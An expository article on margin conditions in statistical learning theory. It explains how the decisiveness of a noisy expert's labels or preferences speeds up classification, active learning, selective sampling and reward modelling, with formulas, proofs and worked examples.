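# Margin Conditions in Learning from Noisy Expert Preferences and Demonstrations

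## What a margin condition assumes about an expert

In machine learning, a margin condition is an assumption about how decisively an expert answers. The expert may be a person or another model, and the learner is a program that trains on what the expert does or chooses. An expert's answers can vary. The same driver may brake for a yellow light on Monday and drive through it on Tuesday, and the same reader may prefer one of two summaries today and the other next week. The learner has to infer what the expert favours from these inconsistent answers, which is harder when they are closer to a coin flip. Statisticians developed the main margin conditions around 2000 for sorting items into two classes. Researchers have since applied them to programs that imitate people and to language models that train on human preferences.

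### Actions shown and options compared

Experts supply data through demonstrations or comparisons. In a demonstration, the expert acts in a situation, and the learner records both the situation and the action. Learning from these records is called imitation learning. In a comparison, the expert chooses between two options.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers of language models use both demonstrations and preferences. They first train the model on responses that people wrote. Then they show people pairs of model responses, record which one each person prefers, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. They add the second step partly because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The survey's running example asks who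 the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the second answer was recorded as preferred.

In this theory, a policy is a rule that fixes an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one episode of a task. A single comparison has horizon 1, while a drive across town has a long horizon. Regret is how much worse the learner does than a benchmark policy, usually the one that always takes the expert's favoured action. Sample complexity is the number of recorded answers a learner needs before its regret falls below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Query complexity is the number of times the learner asks the expert. It matters when the learner can choose which situations to ask about, since the learner may then see a million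 situations and ask about only a thousand.

### The expert as a random draw

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) describes the model of the expert that most of this theory uses. In each situation, every available action has a hidden score. A link function turns the scores into probabilities, and the expert draws an action at random according to those probabilities. The learner knows the link function and a family of scoring rules that contains the true one, but it sees only the expert's draws. The simplest link function uses the scores themselves as the probabilities. Another common choice is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

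For comparisons the hidden score is the reward of each option, and the probability depends only on the reward gap u, the favoured option's reward minus the other's. The usual link is the logistic curve, from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the preference probability p, the chance that the expert names the favoured option, at

p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Equal rewards give p = 0.5, and a reward gap of 1 gives p ≈ 0.73. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change p, so we can learn reward differences from comparisons but not reward levels, as Liu and colleagues point out.

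The margin m measures how far the expert is from indifference, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two options it is the probability of the favoured answer minus the probability of the other one, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. (Without knowing which option the expert favours, one writes |2p − 1|.) Putting the Bradley–Terry formula into this gives

m = 2/(1 + e^(−u)) − 1 = (1 − e^(−u))/(1 + e^(−u)) = tanh(u/2),

where the last step multiplies top and bottom by e^(u/2) and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. A gap of 1 therefore means a margin of about 0.46. A gap of 0.1 gives only 0.05, since for small gaps the margin is close to u/2, while a gap of 4 gives 0.96. However large the gap, the margin never quite reaches 1.

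These figures depend on the link. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, so a gap of 1 gives p ≈ 0.84 and a margin of about 0.68. A reward gap therefore measures decisiveness only once the link is fixed, whereas a margin can be calculated directly from the frequencies of the answers.

With more than two options, the margin is the top option's probability minus the runner-up's. Sekhari and colleagues define it this way, and so do Mohri and Zhong in *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025), a paper on classification. An expert who picks among four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a margin of 0.2, even though they pick the favoured action less than half the time. With probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the margin is zero, but the expert's choices still rule out two of the four actions.

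An expert can have a large margin and still be wrong, because a margin measures only consistency. *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) gives the example of a search company that pays people to judge whether kings.nhl.com is a good result for the query "nhl new york team". It is a bad result, because the intended team is the Rangers. A person who firmly believed otherwise would give the wrong label every time, with a margin of 1. The theorems mostly set this problem aside by using a benchmark policy that chooses whatever the expert favours, and Sekhari and colleagues note that this may not be the best policy for the task.

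The word "margin" has another use in the same field. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a margin from the reward gap inside a training loss to push a model to score the preferred response higher by a set amount. This margin is a training device and involves no assumption about how often the expert wavers.

### Three forms of the condition

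**Hard margin.** The strictest form, also called Massart noise, requires the margin to be at least some fixed positive number m₀ in every situation. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, write it as |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h, where η(x) is the probability that item x has the label 1, so their h is on the same scale as m. A special case is an expert who errs at the same rate in every situation. If that rate is one quarter, the margin is always 0.5.

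A hard margin is a strong assumption. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, give blurry images and ambiguous text as cases where some items are much harder to label than others. They also show that, under a logistic link, the assumption requires the score to stay at least a fixed distance from zero in every situation, which rules out many ordinary distributions. For instance, if the differences in reward between paired responses follow a bell curve centred on zero, some pairs will come arbitrarily close to a tie, and no positive m₀ will satisfy the condition.

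**Soft margin condition.** The softer form, which Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced in 1999, tolerates close calls as long as they are rare. It requires that for every t > 0

P(m ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ρ,

where the probability is over the situations that come up, c is a constant and the exponent ρ sets how quickly close calls thin out near zero. Take c = 1 and ask how many situations may have a margin of 0.05 or less. With ρ = ½ the answer is up to 22 per cent of them, with ρ = 1 it is 5 per cent, and with ρ = 2 it is a quarter of one per cent. The bell curve of reward differences satisfies the condition with ρ = 1, because the chance of landing within a small distance of zero grows in proportion to that distance. For ρ above 1 the close calls must be scarcer than that: the density of the margins has to fall to nothing at zero. So ρ = 1 is roughly what one gets for free from a smooth spread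 of differences, and anything larger is a real claim about the expert or about how someone chose the questions.

**Small-margin count.** Both of these forms describe situations in advance, and the soft one requires them to follow a probability distribution. A learner that works through a stream of situations may have no such distribution. Dekel and colleagues let an adversary choose each situation after seeing what the learner has done so far, so every situation could be a close call. They therefore define T_ε as the number of rounds, out of T, in which the margin is at most ε. Their guarantees hold for any sequence and get weaker as T_ε grows. The learner cannot compute T_ε, since it depends on the expert's hidden probabilities, but a theorem can use it to state a guarantee in terms of the close calls that actually occurred.

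A hard margin of m₀ makes T_ε zero for every ε below m₀. It also implies the soft condition for every ρ, with c = (1/m₀)^ρ. If the situations come from a distribution that satisfies the soft condition, T_ε is on average at most c·ε^ρ·T. For example, with c = ρ = 1, a run of 10,000 rounds contains on average at most 500 with a margin of 0.05 or less.

At one extreme, a noiseless expert always gives the favoured answer, so m = 1 everywhere and T_ε = 0 for every ε below 1. At the other, a fully noisy expert flips a coin, so m = 0 everywhere and every round counts as a close call. In Massart and Nédélec's notation, h = 1 allows only the noiseless expert, while h = 0 allows every expert. Setting ρ = 0 in the soft condition also imposes no restriction.

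Papers differ on what happens as ρ grows without limit. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) both describe the limit as a hard margin, and the latter treats the noiseless expert as a special case. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) calls the limit "noiseless" in one place and a hard margin in another. The descriptions differ because the limit depends on the constant c. If c stays fixed, c·t^ρ shrinks to zero for every t below 1, so the margin cannot be below 1 and the expert is noiseless. If c can grow with ρ, as (1/m₀)^ρ does, the limit is a hard margin of m₀.

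### Differences in notation

The soft condition appears in several equivalent forms. Some versions use the distance of p from ½, which is half of m. This changes the constant but not the exponent. If C is the constant for that distance, the constant for m is c = C/2^ρ. Other versions write the exponent ρ as α/(1 − α), with α between 0 and 1, which gives α = ρ/(1 + ρ). For example, α = ½ corresponds to ρ = 1, and α = ¾ to ρ = 3. In some papers, however, α denotes the exponent ρ itself.

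| Work | Distance measured | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Audibert and Tsybakov | m/2 | α, equal to ρ |
| Dekel and colleagues | m | α, equal to ρ |
| Sekhari and colleagues | m | ρ |
| Luo and colleagues | m/2 | α/(1 − α) |
| Mohri and Zhong | m | α/(1 − α) |
| Hanneke and colleagues | m/2 | α/(1 − α) |

The definitions differ in two ways beyond notation. Audibert and Tsybakov leave exact ties out of the condition, so an expert who always chooses by coin flip satisfies it for any ρ. This is harmless for their purpose, because both choices are equally good in an exact tie. Luo and colleagues impose the condition only on comparisons between the best response to a prompt and each alternative, so it does not limit how often two mediocre responses tie.

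Luo and colleagues also convert their condition on probabilities into one on rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry link, p − ½ is never more than u/4, so any pair with a reward gap of at most t has p within t/4 of ½. The condition therefore limits how often small reward gaps occur, with the same exponent ρ and a constant smaller by a factor of 4^ρ. The same argument works for Thurstone's link with a different constant. This conversion is useful because researchers can estimate choice probabilities from repeated answers but cannot observe rewards.

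### Asking the same question many times

The simplest way to find out what a wavering expert favours is to ask again and take the majority. Suppose the learner puts one two-option question to the expert k times, and each answer is a fresh draw with margin m. Score a favoured answer as +1 and the other as −1. The average score then has expected value m, and the majority can be wrong only if the average comes out at zero or below, a shortfall of at least m. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its expected value, limits the chance of such a shortfall:

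P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−k·m²/2).

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the two-sided version, which has an extra factor of 2, to averages of estimates built from evaluators' votes, but only one direction matters here.

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which means k ≥ 2·ln(20)/m², or about 6/m². That is 24 answers at m = 0.5, about 600 at m = 0.1 and about 60,000 at m = 0.01. The bound is conservative, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution lowers the first two figures to 9 and roughly 270. Cutting the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the number of answers needed by about 25 under the bound and about 30 under the exact calculation. No number of answers is enough for the coin-flipper, who has no favourite.

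Much here depends on the assumption that each answer is a fresh draw. A person asked the same question ten times in a row will probably remember the first answer and repeat it, so the ten answers provide little more information than one. Asking ten different people avoids this, but it measures how far the group agrees, which is a different margin from any one member's.

A learner that knows the expert has a hard margin of m₀ can fix k in advance for every question, at about 6/m₀². Under the soft condition no single k works for all questions, because some margins will be smaller than any level chosen in advance. The learner can still pick a level t and collect about 6/t² answers on each question, but the majority may then be unreliable on a share of at most c·t^ρ of the questions. A mistake on one of these questions adds little regret when regret measures how often the learner matches the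 expert's answers. An expert who favours one option with probability 0.55 names the other with probability 0.45, so choosing the wrong one adds 0.1 to the regret, which is the margin.

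## How margins speed up learning: results from classification

The mistakes a learner is most likely to make are also the least harmful. When the expert is nearly indifferent, the favoured option is hard to identify, but picking the other one loses only the margin, which is small. Between 1999 and 2007, a few statisticians used this observation to prove theorems about classification, in which a learner studies labelled items and then labels new ones. The expert here is whoever supplies the labels, and n is the number of labels recorded.

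Since a mistake on an item with margin m adds m to the regret, averaging over items gives

excess error = E[m × 1{the learner picks the unfavoured label}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Excess error is simply regret per item. A learner that picks the unfavoured label for 20 per cent of items, all with a margin of 0.05, has an excess error of 0.01. So does a learner that goes wrong on only 2 per cent of items, if their margin is 0.5.

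### The first fast rates

Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth discrimination analysis*, studied a problem closely related to classification, in which one must decide which of two populations a new observation comes from, given a sample from each. The best rule picks the population with the higher density at that point, so the decision is hard where the two densities are nearly equal. Mammen and Tsybakov assumed that the region where the densities differ by at most t has size at most c·t^ρ, which is another form of the soft margin condition.

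In their setting the exponent depends on how steeply the densities cross. If the difference between the densities passes through zero with a non-zero slope, ρ = 1. If the first r derivatives of the difference vanish at the crossing, ρ = 1/(r + 1). For example, a difference that grows like the cube of the distance from the boundary gives ρ = 1/3.

Under this condition the excess error can shrink faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which the average of n noisy measurements converges to the true value. Earlier theorems typically gave no faster rate unless the labels were noise-free. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal aggregation of classifiers in statistical learning*, extended the result to classification and showed that a learner can reach the fast rate without knowing ρ.

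### From small variance to fast rates

The mechanism is easiest to see in empirical risk minimisation, where the learner picks, from a fixed class of rules, the one that disagrees least often with the recorded labels. Suppose the class contains the best rule, which always predicts the favoured label, and a rival that differs from it on a share D of items. Each recorded label scores +1 if only the rival mispredicts it, −1 if only the best rule does, and 0 if the two rules agree. The learner ranks the rival above the best rule only if the average score is below zero.

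The expected score is the rival's excess error, ε. The score is nonzero only where the rules differ, so its variance is at most D, and the average of n scores has a standard deviation of at most √(D/n). The rival therefore has a realistic chance of winning only if ε is no more than a small multiple of √(D/n). The next step is to work out how large D can be for a given ε.

Without a margin condition, D can be as large as 1, because the rival may differ from the best rule everywhere if the margins are tiny. In that case, ε is of order n^(−1/2).

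Under a hard margin of m₀, every item on which the rules differ costs at least m₀. So ε ≥ m₀·D, which means D ≤ ε/m₀. Putting this into the standard deviation gives

ε ≲ √(ε/(m₀·n)), and hence ε ≲ 1/(m₀·n),

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The gain comes from a feedback loop. A rival with a small excess error can differ from the best rule on only a few items, so the comparison between them contains little noise, and the learner can detect a smaller difference.

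For the soft condition, Tsybakov uses a short argument. At most c·t^ρ of the items have a margin of t or less, so the rules must differ on at least D − c·t^ρ items whose margin is above t. Therefore ε ≥ t·(D − c·t^ρ) for every t. Choosing t so that c·t^ρ = D/2 gives

ε ≥ (D/2)·(D/(2c))^(1/ρ).

Turned around, D is at most a constant times ε^α, where α = ρ/(1 + ρ) is the alternative exponent from the previous section. The same substitution as before yields ε^(2−α) ≲ 1/n, or

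ε ≲ n^(−1/(2−α)) = n^(−(1+ρ)/(2+ρ)).

The table leaves out constant factors, so the figures are only good for comparing rows.

| Condition | Rate | Excess error at n = 10,000 | Labels for an excess error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Soft, ρ = 1 | n^(−2/3) | 0.002 | 1,000 |
| Soft, ρ = 2 | n^(−3/4) | 0.001 | 460 |
| Soft, ρ = 3 | n^(−4/5) | 0.0006 | 320 |
| Hard, m₀ = 0.5 | 1/(m₀·n) | 0.0002 | 200 |

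Most of the saving in labels comes from reaching ρ = 1, which a smooth spread of differences gives without further assumptions. Going from no margin condition to ρ = 1 cuts the number of labels needed tenfold, and going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 3 cuts it by a further factor of about three.

A real class contains many competing rules, and the more there are, the more likely it is that a worse rule fits the sample best by chance. The usual measure of a class's richness is its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension V, the size of the largest set of items that its rules can label in every possible way. Half-spaces, which are rules that split d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, have V = d + 1. In the bounds, V/n replaces 1/n.

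Some classes are too rich to have a finite V, such as the class of all regions of the plane with smooth boundaries. Tsybakov measures the complexity of these classes with an exponent q, which equals (d − 1)/γ for boundaries with γ derivatives in d dimensions, and obtains the rate n^(−(1+ρ)/(2+ρ+qρ)) when q is below 1. For a curve with two derivatives in the plane and ρ = 1, the rate is n^(−4/7), compared with n^(−2/3) for a class of finite V. Tsybakov also proves that no learner can improve on this rate for smooth boundaries.

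### What a hard margin costs compared with no noise

Massart and Nédélec worked out how the bound depends on the size of the margin as well as on n. If m₀ is larger than √(V/n), the expected excess error of empirical risk minimisation, in the worst case, is at most a constant times

(V/(n·m₀)) × (1 + ln(n·m₀²/V)),

and no learner can do better than a constant times V/(n·m₀). If m₀ is smaller than √(V/n), both bounds become √(V/n), exactly as if there were no margin condition.

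With a noiseless expert, the excess error is V/n, again up to a logarithmic factor. A hard margin therefore multiplies the excess error by about 1/m₀, so the learner needs about 1/m₀ times as many labels to reach the same error. Settling one item by majority vote takes about 1/m₀² labels, but the overall factor is only 1/m₀ because a wrong answer on an unsettled item adds only m₀ to the excess error on that item.

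If V = 10 and n = 100,000, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess error is 0.0001 with a noiseless expert, 0.0002 with a margin of 0.5, and 0.001 with a margin of 0.1. A guaranteed margin below 0.01 doesn't help.

Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi had earlier proved bounds of order √(L·V/n), where L is the overall rate at which the expert departs from the favoured label. If the expert errs a quarter of the time on every item, then L = 0.25 and the bound is 0.005 for the same V and n. The margin is 0.5, so Massart and Nédélec's bound is 25 times smaller. The margin bound therefore guarantees fast learning when the expert clearly favours one label on each item, whereas the older bounds required an expert who almost never erred.

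Whether the logarithm in the upper bound is necessary depends on the class. Massart and Nédélec remove it when there are only V distinct items and the class contains every possible labelling of them. They prove that it is necessary for half-spaces in two or more dimensions, at least when the learner must return a half-space. The VC dimension alone therefore does not determine the exact bound under a hard margin.

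### Why the hardest margin lies in between

If a small margin both slows learning and makes mistakes less harmful, some intermediate margin must be the worst. We can find it using a single repeated question. Suppose a two-option question comes up T times with a constant margin m. Each time, the learner guesses the favoured option by taking the majority of the answers so far, then hears the expert's next answer.

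After k answers the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−k·m²/2), by the Hoeffding bound in the previous section. Adding this up over all k gives about 2/m² wrong guesses when m is small. Each costs m, so the total regret is at most about 2/m. It also cannot exceed m·T, the cost of guessing wrong every time. Regret is therefore of order

min(m·T, 1/m),

which is largest when the two terms are equal, at m = 1/√T. For T = 10,000:

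| Margin m | m·T | 1/m | Regret (order of magnitude) | Total information in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 201 |

The last column shows why even a better learner would have the same peak. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data separate two hypotheses, here an expert who favours the first option with margin m and an expert who favours the second with the same margin. Massart and Nédélec calculate that one answer contributes m·ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)), or about 2m² for small m. At m = 0.001, ten thousand answers add up to 0.02, far too little to tell the experts apart, but the learner loses little by guessing. At m = 0.1 the total is about 200, and the learner can identify the better option long before the last round. At m = 0.01 the total is about 2, so the evidence is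 only just becoming usable by the last round.

A fully noisy expert causes no regret, even though the learner learns nothing, because neither option is better. A noiseless expert causes at most one mistake. The n^(−1/2) rate for learning without a margin condition comes from guarding against noise levels between these two extremes, where the total regret is √T over T rounds, or 1/√T per round.

The hardest margin also shrinks as T grows. At a million rounds it is 0.001, with regret of order 1,000. A margin of 0.01 is the hardest at ten thousand rounds, but if an expert's margin stays at 0.01, regret is still only of order 100 after a million rounds. So for any fixed positive margin, the n^(−1/2) bound eventually becomes too loose.

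### Smooth preferences and rates faster than 1/n

By the mid-2000s, many researchers conjectured that no learner could beat a rate of 1/n. This limit seemed natural because an item that turns up with probability 1/n is missing from about 37 per cent of samples of size n, and the learner can then only guess its label. Many also conjectured that choosing a rule directly, as empirical risk minimisation does, is better than using a plug-in rule, which estimates the expert's probabilities and predicts whichever label comes out above one half. Mammen and Tsybakov had argued that plug-in rules could not guarantee fast rates.

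Audibert and Tsybakov refuted both conjectures by assuming that the expert's probabilities change smoothly from one item to the next. A missing item then matters less, because its neighbours indicate what the expert would have said. Their argument starts from a simple fact. If every estimated probability is within δ of the true one, the plug-in rule can go wrong only on items whose margin is at most 2δ. Each such mistake costs at most 2δ, and at most c·(2δ)^ρ of the items are at risk, so

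excess error ≤ c·(2δ)^(1+ρ).

With δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the bound is 0.1 without a margin condition, 0.01 for ρ = 1 and 0.001 for ρ = 2. The probability estimates are equally accurate in all three cases, so the margin condition lowers the bound without making the probabilities easier to estimate.

When items are described by d numbers and the label probabilities have smoothness β (roughly, β derivatives), the rate is n^(−β(1+ρ)/(2β+d)). This is faster than 1/n whenever (ρ − 1)β > d. Audibert and Tsybakov give an example in which the probability of one label peaks at one half at the centre of a ball and falls off with the square of the distance from it. In this example ρ = d/2, so in four dimensions the rate approaches n^(−3/2) as β grows.

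The example is odd because the expert favours the same label everywhere except at the central point, where there is a tie. This is unavoidable in this setting, since Audibert and Tsybakov prove that rates faster than 1/n are impossible if the expert's preference switches between labels anywhere inside the region that the items cover. A smooth probability that crosses one half must be close to one half for a fair number of items.

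Under a hard margin, the excess error falls even faster, exponentially in n. The plug-in rule can then fail only if an estimate is off by at least m₀/2, and the chance of such a large error shrinks exponentially. But a smooth probability can't jump from below one half to above it. For smoothness and a hard margin to hold together, there must be something like a gap, with no items in it, between the items for which the expert favours one label and those for which the expert favours the other.

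These rates also assume that the items cover their region fairly evenly. If some parts are very sparse, the learner has too few neighbours to consult there, and Audibert and Tsybakov show that the best possible rate becomes n^(−β(1+ρ)/((2+ρ)β+d)), which is never faster than 1/n. For β = 2, d = 2 and ρ = 1, the exponent drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Without a margin condition it would be 1/3 in either case, so sparse coverage halves the improvement from the margin.

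### Closing a twenty-year gap

For classes of finite VC dimension under the soft condition, one question stayed open after these papers. Massart and Nédélec's analysis gave empirical risk minimisation an excess error of order ((V/n)·log(n/V))^(1/(2−α)), while the best lower bound lacked the logarithm. In August 2026 Hanneke and colleagues proved that the lower bound is the right one. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure, their learner has an excess error of at most

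C·((V + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α)),

where C depends on the constants in the margin condition.

Their algorithm, called MERIT, sorts the items into regions by how noisy the expert appears to be. It starts with every item in one region and repeats three steps:

1. Keep only the rules whose error on the current region is close to the lowest.
2. Look for two surviving rules that have nearly the same error but disagree on many items. If the expert leaned clearly one way on those items, one of the rules would be noticeably worse, so the expert must be close to indifferent there. Move those items to a noisier region.
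3. Once no such pair remains, treat the items left behind as if they had a hard margin, then repeat the process on the noisier region with a smaller assumed margin.

The assumed margin halves with each repetition, and there are few repetitions, only six for a million labels per unit of V. In the last region the learner assumes no margin, which does little harm because the soft condition keeps that region small. MERIT then returns a single rule from the original class that does nearly as well as the best one in every region.

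Surprisingly, the learner can return a single rule from the class. With a noiseless expert, some classes have no optimal learner that does this, and Hanneke's own 2016 solution for that case took a majority vote over many rules.

The theorem settles the form of the bound, but it is far from practical. At V = 10, n = 100,000 and ρ = 1, removing the logarithm would lower the bound by a factor of about four. However, at ρ = 1 the proof requires n to exceed V + log(1/δ) by a factor of order 12^24, or about 8 × 10^25. MERIT also requires c, ρ and δ to be given in advance, whereas Tsybakov's learner adapts to an unknown margin with some extra logarithms in its bound. Hanneke and colleagues list adaptation to unknown parameters and efficient computation among the open problems. Their theorem also excludes the hard margin, and its constants grow without limit as α approaches 1.

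### Choosing which labels to buy

All these results concern passive learning, in which the labelled items are drawn at random. In active learning, the learner can choose to have items labelled where the expert's preference is still in doubt.

The saving is largest when the class is simple. Suppose items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the expert favours "no" below a hidden cutoff and "yes" above it, with a hard margin of 0.5. An active learner can run a binary search in which it queries the midpoint repeatedly, takes the majority answer, discards half the interval and repeats. Finding the cutoff to within a thousandth takes 10 halvings. By the Hoeffding bound, 43 answers at each midpoint keep the total chance of error below 5 per cent, for 430 labels in all. A passive learner needs several thousand labels for a few to land inside a window of width 0.001. For a precision of one millionth,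 the active learner needs 20 halvings with 48 answers each, or 960 labels, while the passive learner needs several million.

The saving is smaller under the soft condition, because the binary search converges on the items where the expert is least decisive. Suppose the margin at distance w from the cutoff is w^(1/ρ). The learner needs about w^(−2/ρ) labels to tell which side of the cutoff an item at that distance lies on, and stopping there leaves an excess error of about w × w^(1/ρ). The excess error after n labels therefore shrinks at a rate of n^(−(1+ρ)/2), compared with n^(−(1+ρ)/(2+ρ)) for passive learning. With ρ = 1, reaching an excess error of 0.01 takes about 100 labels instead of 1,000. Rui Castro and Robert Nowak proved in 2008 that no active learner can improve on this exponent, and derived similar rates for smooth boundaries in higher dimensions.

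In 2015, Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang extended the comparison to every class of finite VC dimension V. Under the soft condition, active learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning once the target error ε is small enough. For ρ up to 1, active learning needs roughly V·ε^(−2/(1+ρ)) labels whatever the class, while passive learning needs roughly V·ε^(−(2+ρ)/(1+ρ)).

For larger ρ, the advantage depends on the structure of the class, and it can nearly vanish when the expert is very decisive. Suppose the learner knows that at most one of a thousand items has the label "yes". Even if the expert never errs, each "no" rules out only one candidate, so binary search doesn't help and the learner may have to ask about almost every item.

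## Theorems on asking the expert about one decision at a time

In selective sampling, the learner decides whether to ask the expert about each situation but, unlike a learner that runs a binary search, doesn't choose which situations arise. For example, a search engine must handle all queries in the order people type them and can only decide which results to send to a paid judge. In each of T rounds, a situation arrives, the learner picks an action, and it then either asks the expert or moves on. Regret counts every round, whether or not the learner asked. An adversary may choose the situations, so most of the theorems use the small-margin count T_ε, the number of rounds with a margin of at most ε.

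### Linear models of the expert

Dekel and colleagues describe each situation by a vector x of d numbers, with length at most 1, and assume that the expert answers +1 with probability (1 + u·x)/2 for some hidden vector u. The margin is |u·x|, and the close calls are the situations where x is nearly perpendicular to u. The learner computes an estimate w of u by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and predicts the sign of w·x. It also computes an uncertainty θ such that, with high probability, w·x lies within θ of u·x. It asks the expert only if |w·x| ≤ θ, because only then could u·x have the opposite sign.

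The uncertainty depends on the direction of x. If the learner has already asked k times about situations in the same direction, θ is about 1/√k times a logarithmic factor. An adversary can force more queries by presenting a new direction, but there are only d independent ones. For every ε > 0, Dekel and colleagues obtain

regret ≲ ε·T_ε + d·log(T)/ε,

queries ≲ T_ε + d²·log²(T)/ε².

An earlier algorithm by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman needed about d³/ε⁴ queries, which is 100·d times as many at ε = 0.1. Other earlier algorithms required the adversary to fix all the situations in advance. The constants in the proven bounds are still large. With a million rounds and a 5 per cent chance of failure, θ falls to 0.1 only after more than 60,000 queries in one direction.

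*Selective sampling algorithms for cost-sensitive multiclass prediction* (Agarwal, 2013) extended the approach to more than two labels and to generalized linear models, in which a link function turns linear scores into probabilities. Depending on the margin, the number of labels needed ranged from the same as in passive learning to exponentially fewer.

### SAGE: asking when plausible models disagree

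In 2023 Sekhari and colleagues removed the restriction to linear models. Their algorithm, SAGE, works with any class F of scoring rules that contains the expert's true rule. It relies on an online regression oracle, a procedure that forecasts each of the expert's answers and updates after receiving the actual one. The oracle's total loss must exceed that of the best rule in F by no more than a known amount, Reg. For a finite class, Reg is of order log|F|, or about 14 for a million rules. For linear rules in d dimensions, it is of order d·log T.

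In each round SAGE does the following:

1. It takes the oracle's current rule and picks the action with the highest predicted probability.
2. It finds the plausible rules, meaning those in F that have stayed close to the oracle's forecasts on the situations it has asked about. The sum of the squared differences must stay below a threshold of order Reg.
3. It computes W, the largest distance between the oracle's rule and any plausible rule in the current situation.
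4. It asks the expert if the estimated margin is no larger than a fixed multiple of W, and passes the answer to the oracle. Otherwise the oracle's rule stays as it is.

With two options and the simplest link, the multiple is 1. Suppose the oracle estimates that the expert picks the left option 65 per cent of the time, which gives an estimated margin of 0.3. If W = 0.2, every plausible rule gives the left option a lead of at least 0.1, so SAGE does not need to query the expert. If W = 0.4, some plausible rule may put the right option ahead, so SAGE queries the expert.

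Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the link, the guarantees are

regret ≲ min over ε of (ε·T_ε + Reg/ε),

queries ≲ min over ε of (T_ε + Reg·E/ε²),

where E is the eluder dimension of F, a measure of how long situations can go on surprising a learner. SAGE doesn't use ε or T_ε. They appear only in the analysis, so each bound holds for whichever ε makes it smallest.

For example, suppose that Reg = 10, E = 10, and 20,000 of a million rounds have a margin of 0.01, while the rest have a margin of at least 0.3. An ε just below 0.3 gives a query bound of about 21,100, nearly all of it from the 20,000 small-margin rounds. The regret bound is smallest at ε ≈ 0.022, where it is about 900. Without any margin condition, the regret bound would be √(Reg·T), or about 3,160, which is again a rate of 1/√T per round.

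Under a hard margin of m₀, the bounds become Reg/m₀ for regret and Reg·E/m₀² for queries, and apart from logarithms neither grows with T.

### Why skipping a question costs nothing

The proof is short for two options with the simplest link. Let g*(x) be the probability that the expert picks the right option minus the probability of the left one. Its sign gives the favoured option and its size is the margin. Let g_t be the oracle's estimate of g*, and record each answer y as +1 for right and −1 for left, so that the expected value of y is g*. Expanding the squares gives

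E[(g_t − y)² − (g* − y)²] = (g_t − g*)².

The left-hand side is the oracle's expected extra loss compared with the true rule. Since the total extra loss is at most Reg, adding up over the rounds with a query and allowing for chance gives

Σ (g_t − g*)² ≲ Reg + log(T/δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The true rule therefore counts as plausible, and |g_t − g*| ≤ W in every round.

A wrong choice costs |g*|, and the regret splits into three parts.

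At most T_ε rounds have a margin of ε or less. Each adds at most ε to the regret, so together they add at most ε·T_ε.

In rounds where SAGE did not query the expert, |g_t| > W ≥ |g_t − g*|. The estimate g_t is further from zero than from the true value g*, so the two have the same sign. SAGE therefore picked the favoured option, and the regret is zero.

*Rounds with a query and a margin above ε.* If SAGE chose wrongly, g_t and g* have opposite signs, so |g_t − g*| ≥ |g*| > ε. The cost is then at most

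|g*| ≤ |g_t − g*| ≤ (g_t − g*)²/ε,

and by the bound on the squared errors these rounds add up to at most about (Reg + log(T/δ))/ε.

The regret bound is the sum of the three parts. Dekel and colleagues divide the rounds the same way in their proof for the linear case. With high probability, SAGE incurs no regret on the rounds where it doesn't query the expert, so the eluder dimension affects only the number of queries. In an earlier analysis by Yinglun Zhu and Robert Nowak, a complexity measure of this kind appears in the regret bound as well.

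### The eluder dimension and the number of queries

At most T_ε queries fall on close calls. In any other round with a query, |g*| > ε and |g_t| ≤ W, so

ε < |g*| ≤ |g_t| + |g_t − g*| ≤ 2W.

Some plausible rule must therefore differ from the oracle's estimate by at least ε/2. How often this can happen depends on how much the learner can infer about some situations from the answers in others.

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure this. At scale b, it is the length of the longest sequence of situations x₁, …, x_m in which each one can still come as a surprise after all the earlier ones. Formally, for every i, the class F must contain a rule f_i that nearly matches the true rule f* on the earlier situations,

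Σ_{j<i} (f_i(x_j) − f*(x_j))² ≤ b²,

but differs from it by more than b at x_i. The dimension used in the bound is the largest such length over all scales above a level proportional to ε.

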